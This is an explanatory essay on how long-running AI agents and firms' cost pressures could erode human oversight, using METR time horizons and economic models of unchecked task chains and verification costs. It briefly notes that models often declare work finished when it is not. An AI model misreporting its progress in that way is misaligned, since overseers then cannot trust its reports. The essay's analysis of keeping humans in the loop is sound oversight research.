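# Why an AI agent that works on a task indefinitely would remove humans from the loop, and why that deserves caution

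## What it means to be in the loop, and how endless work would take people out

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for instance by running code or sending messages, and decides its next step based on the result. While a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer, an agent given a goal may carry out hundreds of actions before anyone looks at what it has done. Programmers took up agents first. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models. Smaller uses included customer service, sales and finance.

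People oversee an agent mainly when it stops, asks for permission or hands over a result. An agent that can keep working without help does these things less often, and one whose task never ends has no final result for anybody to review. In the extreme case, the agent would work indefinitely with no person involved. Whether this would happen depends on what kind of stopping is meant and who decides that the agent should stop.

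### Where a person gets a say

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes, chooses a supplier, and waits for the procurement manager to approve the price. It then places the order and tracks it until delivery. The manager might take two days to answer, and delivery might take three weeks.

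An oversight point is a moment when a person can approve, correct or stop the work before it goes further. The request to approve the price is a type of oversight point called a permission check. The harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and memory, and records what it does) holds the order until the manager answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user to approve each action by default, though users can switch on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. There are other kinds of oversight points too. The purchasing agent might ask whether a cheaper part from another maker would do, or the manager might interrupt it after hearing that the supplier is in trouble. Somebody can also review the result once the parts have arrived.

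These moments have different triggers. A rule in the harness triggers the permission check, however sure the agent is. The agent asks a question only if it notices that it lacks something, and a person interrupts only if they notice that something is wrong. Review requires a finished piece of work.

A run is the stretch of work an agent does between one human input and the next. Anthropic calls this a turn, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on records of companies' use of Claude Code, uses the same term. In Anthropic's measurements, a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

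The purchasing agent Prakash describes has a human in the loop, because no order goes out until the manager has agreed to the price. If the company changes one setting so that the agent orders by itself, while the manager watches a list of pending orders and can cancel any of them, the manager is on the loop. If the company drops the list, or gives nobody the job of reading it, people are out of the loop, and the company learns what it has bought when the invoice arrives. The same model chooses suppliers equally well in all three cases.

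Having a human in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when the human does nothing. If a manager in the loop goes on holiday, the company's orders wait for approval, whereas if the manager is on the loop, every order goes through because none needs approval.

The labels fit single actions better than whole agents, since even Prakash's agent collects its quotes unwatched and waits for a person only over the price. Watching an agent also helps only while stopping it would still do some good. If the supplier ships within the hour and the manager reads the list at the end of the day, the manager is on the loop in name only. Some actions, such as sending a message, are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, so watching can't help once the agent has taken them.

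### How an agent keeps going for days

Most agents run on a cycle that engineers call the agentic loop. The model reads the goal and what has happened so far and chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Nothing in the cycle itself limits how many times it can repeat, but in practice the model's memory does. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every action and result takes up some of that space. In *Long-running Agents*, a guide to how developers work around this limit, Osmani (2026) notes that the quality of a model's work drops well before the window is full, and that no window on any developer's roadmap would hold a 24-hour run. Starting a new session clears the window, but the model then has no memory of the previous session.

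So developers keep the agent's memory in files. The simplest version Osmani describes is a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, gives it to the agent with notes from earlier rounds, tests the result, records what happened, updates the list and starts again. The agent begins each round with no memory beyond those files. Anthropic's setup for large programming jobs uses two agents. The first runs once, at the start, and expands the request into a detailed list of features. The second then runs in repeated sessions. In each one, it makes some progress on one feature, runs the tests and leaves a note for the next session.

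Long runs also have to survive crashes. Osmani describes an agent that processes 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one; without a saved checkpoint, it has to start over. Prakash explains a technique called durable execution, which records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the top but skips the steps with recorded results, which brings it back to where it was. If the purchasing agent's computer restarts a week after the order, the agent keeps waiting for the delivery and does not ask for quotes again. An agent also doesn't have to run continuously, because a scheduler can start it every few hours, let it read its notes and do whatever has come up, and shut it down again.

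Some of this machinery helps with oversight. Saved state lets an agent stop and wait for a person. Osmani writes that a paused agent can wait for hours without using any computing power, then resume in under a second once the answer comes. In Prakash's example, the agent spends most of the weeks waiting, partly for the manager. An agent can therefore work for a month and still have a person decide at every point that matters.

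Some harnesses also automate decisions that the user used to make. When an agent says it has finished, some prompt it to check whether it is really done and send it back to work. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has separate "judge" agents decide when a round of work is complete and when to start afresh. Both practices make sense because models often declare a job finished when it isn't, but they also remove a point at which someone would have looked at the work.

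### Work that ends and work that does not

In one of the long jobs that Osmani describes, Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a program that solves a set of equations used in cosmology. Its answers came within one percent of those from an established program. However long such a job takes, it ends, and someone can then compare the result with a reference.

Work on a mailbox has no such end. Osmani uses the term "ambient" for agents that monitor a stream of incoming events and act on each as it arrives, such as those that do inbox triage, content moderation or anomaly detection. Much ordinary business falls between the cosmology program and the mailbox. In a separate piece, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes software that takes tasks from a backlog or a schedule and turns them into continuous work for a group of agents. People step in only when something fails, which he calls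 "management by exception". The purchasing agent is similar, because each replenishment ends when the parts arrive and another begins when the next part runs low.

Endless work still produces things a person could review. The mailbox agent writes one reply at a time, and its owner could read each one before it goes out. But the work has no natural point at which someone would review all of it together. If the owner wants such a review, say on the first of the month, they have to schedule it and then keep to the schedule.

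### What METR's time horizon measures

When people say that agents can now work for a day or more, they are usually quoting the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from picking out a file in a few seconds to jobs of many hours. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, more than 800 timed attempts in all. Then AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to their successes and failures:

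$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. So when a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the agent has a 50% chance of success. That is low for most work, and the horizons that Kwa and colleagues calculated for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

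GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth has since sped up. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. In May 2026 it added a warning to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks far longer than the old ones, and gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which amounts to eightfold growth in a year.

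The trend is more certain than any single value in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

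These time horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously, as METR states on its page of measurements. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so work that would occupy an expert for a whole day may take an agent only a fraction of that time. In practice, runs have been even shorter. When Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, only about one run in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes.

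The horizon also can't show how much supervision an agent needs. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about its limitations, asks whether a future AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no manager. The author says the question has no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

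An agent can also do open-ended work without a long time horizon. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. By the same reasoning, a mailbox agent could run for years on a model whose horizon is a few minutes, provided that no single message needs more than that. A longer horizon lets an agent get further through a *hard* job before it needs help.

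### The argument in steps

With these terms, the argument that indefinite work removes people from the loop goes as follows.

1. People get a say in an agent's work where it stops for permission, asks a question or delivers a result. Otherwise they have to interrupt.
2. The less help an agent needs, the less often it stops or asks.
3. An agent whose task has no end never delivers a final result.
4. So a person enters the work of a capable agent on an endless task only by choosing to interrupt it.
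5. To choose well, the person must know when to interrupt, and the agent's carrying on gives no sign either way.

An agent that needs less help will not necessarily stop less often. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stops, using a sample of 500,000 completed runs. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. A better agent could presumably collect its own test results and pick an approach by itself, though the right approach sometimes depends on what the user would prefer. But it would still lack any password that nobody had given it, and a vague request would still be vague. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex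 tasks as on the simplest.

Permission checks fall outside that link. The purchasing agent stops for the manager because the company set it up to stop, and it would do so however well it could negotiate. So the fact that an agent needs no help doesn't show that a person enters only by interrupting. The argument must also assume that nobody makes the agent stop, which depends on the company and can't be determined by measuring the agent.

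The argument seems strongest when it concerns the burden on whoever is left watching. Anthropic also sorted interruptions by reason and found that users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Users notice such things when the work is on their screen, but nobody sits in front of a mailbox agent for a month. If the agent files a customer's complaint as junk, it keeps running and no message appears, so the owner has no particular reason to look that day. Unlike someone who approves each action, someone who may interrupt at any time must first work out that there is something to judge.

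### Can, will and ought

Discussions of autonomous agents often conflate three claims: that agents can do without human checks, that firms will remove the checks, and that people ought to keep them. Any of these could be true without the others. A firm might drop a check that its agent still needs because the check costs more than the mistakes the firm notices. It might also keep a check that catches nothing because an insurer requires it. And you could accept that an AI purchasing agent gets better prices than a human manager did and still want a person to approve large orders, so that someone is accountable for the money.

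The evidence that agents can do without checks is weaker than the growth of the time horizon suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Models also do worse when the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. In its note on limitations, METR warns that a time horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be handed over, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR adds that an agent needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more of a person's time.

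These findings date from 2026 and may not last long, given how fast the horizons are growing. If the case for keeping human checks rests only on the mistakes agents make today, it will weaken as those mistakes get rarer. Accountability and the harm a rare mistake could do are reasons for checking that do not weaken in the same way. People also disagree about which checks to keep. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that good oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene when it matters, but not to approve every action. This is a defense of being on the loop, and it depends on people being able to tell when intervening matters.

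Whether firms will remove the checks depends at least as much on costs as on the agent's ability. The manager's approval holds up an order for two days. The company could drop that approval even if it expects the agent to make mistakes, as long as it thinks saving two days is worth more than catching the ones the manager would have found.

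## Why a firm saves money by removing a human check

A firm that has a person check an agent's work pays for both the person's time and the delay while the work waits. An order that waits two days for a procurement manager may need only five minutes of the manager's attention.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of the time people spend on a job in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat a job as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must be complete before the firm has anything to sell, and ask which division of the steps between people and AI takes the least human time.

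### Three ways to do a step

A person can do a step by hand. In what Demirer and colleagues call augmentation, the AI does the step and a person checks the output, asking again until it is right. In automation, the AI does the step and feeds the output unchecked into its own next step. An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the final output.

Their example is a data scientist who chooses a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The scientist could have the AI do the middle three steps and read only the draft. Nobody would then look at the data or the analysis separately.

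A firm in this model never lets AI output through without a human check at some point, because every chain of AI steps ends in a check, and so does any AI step that stands alone. The firm only chooses how far apart to put the checks.

Suppose that requesting and checking one attempt takes a person $t$ minutes, and that the AI gets the step right with probability $q$. The person repeats this until it works, which takes $1/q$ attempts on average, so the expected human time is $t/q$. A chain works only if the AI gets every step right. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances, and the expected human time for a chain of $n$ steps is

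$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

Here $t$ is the time to check the last step alone, because nobody checks the earlier steps. Making the chain one step longer adds no checking to an attempt, but it makes the attempt more likely to fail, and then the person has to start again.

With $t$ = 10 minutes and $q$ = 0.95 for each of three steps, a person who checks them separately spends an expected 10/0.95 = 10.5 minutes on each, or 31.6 minutes in all. All three steps succeed together with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so checking them as one chain takes an expected 10/0.857 = 11.7 minutes. The chain fails about one time in seven, compared with one in twenty for a single step, but checking it as a whole still saves the person about 20 minutes. Each step added to the chain adds about half a minute of retries, while checking that step separately would add ten and a half minutes.

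### Why the AI gets steps that people do better

The usual rule in economics, comparative advantage, would give each step to whoever does it more cheaply. Chains break this rule. Demirer and colleagues show it with three steps, whose times are in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected human time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
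| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and leave step 3 to the AI, which takes 35.4 in total. But the person spends the least time, 15.6, when the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the last. That is less than half as much time, even though the chain fails about three times in four.

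The AI is bad at step 2, and chaining only steps 2 and 3 would cost more than treating them separately (14.8, against 10.4). The long chain saves money because of step 1, which the AI nearly always gets right but which takes as long to check as to do. Nobody has to check step 1 inside a chain, but the chain must run through step 2 to get that saving. So the firm gains most by skipping the most laborious check in the job. Demirer and colleagues also prove that however much better a person is at a step, some combination of neighboring steps would make it cheapest to hand that step to the AI.

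The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. The cheapest plan uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but if the suitable steps are consecutive, the firm chains them and hands half the job to AI. Burnham's article for MIT's business school, *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, gives the researchers' comparison of lecturers and tutors. A lecturer prepares material in advance, a stretch of work that AI could take over, while a tutor goes back and forth with the student throughout. Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper, told Burnham that a single very hard step "is going to undermine the entire operation". The three-step example shows that this depends on what lies on the other side of the hard step.

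Human checks also don't necessarily disappear one at a time as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with one hard step and one easy step as the quality of the AI rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and a person checks that step and does the hard one by hand. Just above 0.92, the AI does both steps in sequence, and the person checks only the final output. A firm could therefore keep the same arrangement through several generations of better AI and then reorganize the whole job at the next, so the fact that it has kept a check so far is weak evidence that it will continue to.

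### How long a chain should be

The formula also implies a best distance between checks. Suppose that all steps are alike, which Demirer and colleagues do not require but which makes the sums easy. The human time per step is then $t/(nq^n)$. A longer chain spreads one check over more steps but fails more often. To find the length that minimizes human time per step, take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero:

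$$-\frac{1}{n} - \ln q = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = -\frac{1}{\ln q}$$

The distance between checks is about 20 steps when the AI gets 95% of steps right, 100 steps at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. For a reliable AI, it is close to $1/(1-q)$, the average number of steps up to the first mistake, so halving the error rate doubles the distance. It grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1.

With a ten-minute check and 95% reliability per step, a job of 20 steps takes 28 minutes of human time if a person checks only at the end of the chain, and three and a half hours if a person checks every step. As reliability rises, the best chain length grows and human checks become rarer. But unless the agent is perfect, the best length is finite, so the formula never supports removing the check entirely. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day and gets 99.9% of them right would hand over its work about once a day.

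At the best chain length, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is $q^n = 1/e$, or about 37%, whatever the value of $q$, so the person rejects nearly two results in three. This is tolerable only under the model's assumptions that the final check catches every failure and that the only consequence of a failure is another try.

Neither assumption is safe for an agent. If the person misses one failure in ten, about 15% of the results they accept from a 20-step chain are bad. Checking each step separately, with the same rate of misses, would still leave a flaw in about 10% of the results, which is only somewhat better. But that comparison assumes that a mistake made at step 3 is as easy to see in the final output as it was at step 3. Some failures also don't allow another try. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong part early in a chain, the supplier has the order before anybody checks it.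 The formula also leaves out the work of finding and fixing errors, which other methods of scheduling checks include.

Two more assumptions concern costs. Demirer and colleagues take checking a chain to be no slower than checking its last step by itself, and they treat each run of the AI as free, as it is for a firm with a flat subscription. They point out that chains would save time even if each added step made the check a little longer, which is true, but the best length changes a great deal. Suppose that checking takes ten minutes plus one minute for every step in the chain:

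| AI's chance of getting a step right | Best length, fixed check | Human time per step | Best length, check grows | Human time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 1.4 minutes | 10 | 3.3 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 16 seconds | 27 | 1.8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.6 seconds | 95 | 1.2 minutes |

If each additional step adds a minute to the check, better AI still increases the number of steps between checks, but human time per step can never fall below a minute. A charge for every step the AI runs would also shorten the runs between checks. The case for very long unchecked runs therefore depends heavily on whether a person can judge a thousand steps as quickly as one, and expert checking is expensive.

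### A cheaper checker

A firm with time to redesign its jobs can also save on wages. Demirer and colleagues assume that pay rises with the skills a job demands, and that the firm pays for all of those skills the whole time, even when the worker is using only some of them. If three AI steps run as a chain, the person checking them has to be able to judge only the last kind of output instead of all three. In the ten-minute example, if the three skills are equally demanding and do not overlap, the wage bill for one checker falls to about an eighth of what it was, because the firm pays for a third of the skill for 11.7 minutes instead of all of it for 31.6. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real skills do overlap, so the true saving would be smaller.

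This means the person who reads the data scientist's report no longer needs to know how to fetch the data or build the analysis, so the firm can hire someone without those skills for less money. In the model this is pure gain, because the final check works no matter who does it. In practice, that person is less able to do the one job that remains, and may have trouble noticing that the analysis used the wrong data.

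Demirer and colleagues find that AI can favor both broader and narrower jobs, so cheaper checkers alone don't determine how firms will divide up the work. AI can broaden jobs because a worker who needs fewer skills can cover more of the process. But it may also make it cheaper to pass work between people, which favors narrow jobs.

### The cost of waiting

All of this counts the minutes a person works. It leaves out the hours that the work waits for the person.

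Suppose an agent needs one hour of computing to do a job and pauses ten times for approval, waiting two hours on average each time. The pauses add 20 hours, so the job takes 21. Doubling the agent's speed would save half an hour, while removing one pause would save two hours. As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time, so a firm in a hurry has more to gain from removing checks. Burnham gives this delay as a reason for chains, since every checkpoint slows the whole system.

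Each approval might take a minute. A firm that counted only the wages for ten minutes of work on ten approvals would conclude that the checks cost almost nothing.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. A paused agent can wait without using computing power, as Osmani notes, so waiting costs the firm little if nobody needs the result soon. The parts in Prakash's example take three weeks to arrive, so waiting two days for approval lengthens the process by about a tenth. But if a website is down and an agent has a repair ready, two days is far too long to wait.

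A firm can also keep the check and shorten the wait. If somebody answered within two minutes, the ten pauses would add 20 minutes. But then the firm has to pay someone to be available, including at night if the agents work at night, and every request interrupts that person's other work. A company with hundreds of agents could keep that person busy, but a company with one agent would be paying mostly for idle time and would be more tempted to switch on auto-approval.

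### Do firms chain steps in practice?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model against data on how people already use AI. Their main source was O\*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations, which breaks 872 of them into about 18,000 tasks. They used ratings from earlier research to identify which tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to see which tasks people gave to AI. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order in which people do them, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into the most plausible order.

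They also used a catalog of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps themselves. The catalog has 13,482 steps in 525 groups but no information about AI, so the researchers matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as steps that AI could not do and did not do.

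If firms chain steps, the steps that AI does should come in runs. They do, but the runs are short. In the O\*NET occupations, they average 1.45 steps, which is longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random but still means that more than half are a single step. In the business processes, they average 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 after shuffling. When the researchers kept only the tasks that workers do often, the runs were usually still longer than the shuffled average, but in most versions the difference could have been due to chance.

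AI should also be more likely to do a step when it does the neighboring steps. To test this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the task just before or just after. After they adjusted for the type of occupation or activity, the difference was 4 to 6 points, which is still sizable given that AI does only 13% of tasks overall. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference after the same adjustment. The business processes had too few comparable steps to repeat the test.

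The remaining prediction is that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered through the job. Demirer and colleagues detected no such effect in the O\*NET occupations but found a clear one in the business processes. They suggest that the effect appears where somebody has recorded the real order of the work. That is plausible, but the information about AI is also poorer for the business processes, and the size of the effect changed about sixfold as the researchers varied how close a match they required.

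The order of the O\*NET tasks is a weak point because a language model chose it and might have put similar tasks side by side, creating runs that do not exist in the work. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini on shuffled steps from business processes whose order was documented. It put 70% of adjacent pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested it on logs of eight real processes. Among pairs with a clear order, it got 96% right for traffic fines but only 49% for domestic travel claims, where it placed "Request Payment" at the start of the process, although it comes near the end. The model's ordering is therefore informative but often wrong about which tasks are adjacent, which is what these tests depend on. The runs in the business processes are better evidence because they do not rely on the model's ordering.

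A bigger gap for human oversight is that none of these data record whether anybody checked anything. Two neighboring tasks that people do with Claude could be one unchecked chain, or two conversations whose results somebody read carefully. Anthropic labels conversations as automation or augmentation, but the labels describe how the user and Claude worked on a task, so Demirer and colleagues treat both as AI use. They also stress that they found associations and can't say what causes them. Firms saving on checks could explain the results, but so could a tendency for neighboring tasks to be the same sort of work.

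### Who gains when AI can work by itself

When a firm saves money this way, someone else loses work or earns higher pay. Ide and Talamàs (2023) model this for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Each person in their model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who spend their time on them. This is the same "management by exception" that Osmani describes for groups of agents.

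Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. They compare autonomous agents, which can do routine work and give advice, with non-autonomous agents, which can only advise a person doing the work.

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can leave routine work to agents and handle the exceptions. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough, and people whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose, because an agent can replace them exactly. AI that is only allowed to advise benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it doesn't compete with them for routine work and gives them cheap help with problems they would otherwise take to an expert.

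Ide and Talamàs see signs of both patterns in earlier research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant in customer support helped less skilled staff most. Berger and colleagues found that firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT's release. This shift is closer to what autonomous AI would do.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is strictly lower when AI is not allowed to work autonomously. They assume that computing power is abundant, so if agents can only advise people, there are more potential agents than people to advise. Some computing power then sits idle, and its price falls to zero. Its owners earn a return only when agents can produce things by themselves. The gains from autonomy go largely to experts and to the owners of computing power, who presumably also have more say than most in whether a firm keeps its human checks.

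In their model, much as in the chain formula, each person covers more work as AI improves. An expert can support $1/(h(1-z))$ agents, where $z$ is the share of problems that an agent solves alone and $h$ is the fraction of the expert's time that each request takes. If each request takes half of the expert's time, the expert can support between three and four agents when they solve 42.5% of their problems alone, and about 13 when they solve 85%. The number grows without limit as $z$ approaches 1.

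A company that has its manager approve the agent's orders should lose much less output than one that allows AI only to give advice, because the agent still finds the supplier and does the rest of the work. Ide and Talamàs say that most real uses of AI fall between their two cases. They describe the choice over autonomy as a trade-off between output and inequality, and leave the size of that trade-off to later research.

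That trade-off leaves out mistakes. An agent in their model either solves a problem or produces nothing, so nobody ever acts on a wrong answer and a human check would have no errors to catch.

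## Why checking work does not get cheaper as fast as doing it

Wrong work can look exactly like correct work. An agent may write a program that passes every test but has a security hole, and the firm using it will count the job as a success until somebody breaks in. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around mistakes of this kind. They argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, and that firms will respond by using more and more work that nobody has checked.

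### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the model, the cost to automate a task is

$$c_A = \frac{H}{K\,(A + P)}$$

where $H$ is how complicated the task is, $K$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $P$ is private data, such as a firm's records of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

The cost to verify the result is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

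where $w$ is the wage of an expert who can judge the work, $t$ is the delay before an error shows, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A programming error may show within milliseconds, while a bad investment in a startup may take years to come to light. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. Computing power does not appear in this formula, so buying more of it makes work cheaper to do but no cheaper to check.

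Hiring better experts doesn't always make checking cheaper either. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour needs three hours to detect an error, so a check costs $300. An expert with twice the experience would need half the time, so the same check would cost $225 at a wage of $150 an hour, but $375 at $250 an hour. Catalini and colleagues think that top experts' wages may well rise faster than their speed, which would make the best checkers the most expensive.

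The formula oddly charges the expert's wage for the whole delay. Suppose a procurement manager who earns $50 an hour approves an order from the purchasing agent described earlier. Approval takes five minutes, or about $4 of the manager's time. But the parts arrive three weeks later, so the formula charges for 120 working hours, or $6,000, before dividing by experience. Catalini and colleagues defend this on the grounds that whoever approves the work stays answerable for it until the outcome is known. That responsibility has a real cost, but the cost comes from risk rather than time spent, since a manager with a hundred outstanding orders does not spend three weeks working on each. The formula is more useful for ranking tasks than for estimating what a check costs.

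The delay can be long in agents' work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error showed was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, though, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Somebody reading the record could often have found the error without waiting for its consequences, so $t$ depends partly on how closely people look.

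### Which work gets checked

A firm gives a task to an agent if that costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result if the check costs less than some budget $B$, the most it is willing to pay. These two conditions sort all tasks into four zones. With invented numbers for an economy of 100 tasks:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is cheaper** | 40 ("safe industrial zone") | 30 ("runaway risk zone") |
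| **Person is cheaper** | 10 ("human artisan zone") | 20 ("pure tacit zone") |

Agents can do 70 of the 100 tasks cheaply, and people can afford to check 50. Forty tasks are in both groups, so the *verifiable share* is 40%. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can check the *measurability gap*, which is 70 − 50 = 20 points here. In this case the gap understates the problem, because 10 of the tasks people can afford to check are ones agents don't do, which leaves 30 of the agents' tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure and that the risk comes from the tasks in the runaway risk zone.

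Now suppose that computing power grows until agents can cheaply do 90 of the tasks, adding five from the artisan zone and 15 from the tacit zone. Checked work rises from 40 tasks to 45, and unchecked work rises from 30 to 45. If agents eventually do all 100, people check only 50 of them. Raising that number would require cheaper checks or a larger budget, rather than more computing power.

### When it pays to skip the check

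A firm's budget for checking depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a job is worth $200 to a firm. An agent does it for $5, and a check that catches every error costs $300. The agent gets 2% of jobs wrong, and each error does $20,000 of damage. The firm bears $2,000 of that, and the rest falls on its customers or other people.

If the firm skips the check, its expected profit on each job is

$$200 - 5 - 0.02 \times 2{,}000 = \$155$$

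while the expected result for society, counting everyone's losses, is

$$200 - 5 - 0.02 \times 20{,}000 = -\$205$$

On average, the firm makes money on each job by doing more harm than good. If it paid for the check, it would lose $105 a job.

Making the firm bear the whole loss changes its choice:

| Firm's expected profit per job | Firm bears $2,000 of each error | Firm bears all $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
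| Uses the agent unchecked | $155 | −$205 |
| Uses the agent and checks | −$105 | −$105 |
| Does not use the agent | $0 | $0 |

The firm now stops using the agent for this job rather than checking its work, because a $300 check costs more than the job is worth. Full responsibility puts a person back in the loop only if the check costs less than $195. If it costs $100, a firm that bears the whole loss checks every job and earns $95 on each. A firm that bears only $2,000 of the loss would still skip the $100 check, because checking would save it just $40. Checking would pay only if the firm bore more than $5,000 of the loss from each error.

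The example also depends on the error rate. If the agent got only 0.5% of jobs wrong, unchecked use would earn society $95 a job, and paying $300 for a check to avoid an expected loss of $100 would be a waste. If the agent is reliable enough, then, skipping the check is the right choice for everybody. The problem is that the firm in the example skips it at either error rate.

Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general form. In their model, a firm sets its checking budget to minimize the cost of checks plus its share of the losses. It spends more on checking when it bears a larger share or runs more agents, and less when the agents are better at doing what people intended. If it bears none of the losses, the budget drops to the lowest feasible level. In the AI chain model, by contrast, a bad result only means that the firm has to try again, and the firm always checks in the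 end.

Competition adds to the pressure to skip checking, because a firm that checks the $200 job competes with rivals that earn $155 by not checking. In an MIT Sloan article, Catalini argues that limiting AI to assisting people is unlikely to work under such pressure. The paper argues for liability and insurance rules that make firms carry more of the risk.

### Whether enough people will be able to check

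Catalini and colleagues also think that the supply of good checkers may shrink, for two reasons. One is that people become experts by doing routine work, which is the work firms hand to agents first. A junior lawyer who never drafts contracts may not learn to spot a bad one. In the simplest version of the model, experience changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = T - dS$$

where $T$ is the time people spend practicing, on real work or in simulations, and $d$ on the right-hand side is the share of experience that fades each year. Over the long run, $S$ settles at $T/d$, so halving practice halves experience and doubles the cost of a check at a given wage.

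This would take a long time. If 10% of experience fades each year and practice suddenly halves, experience falls by 20% after five years and 32% after ten. A check then costs 25% more after five years and almost 50% more after ten.

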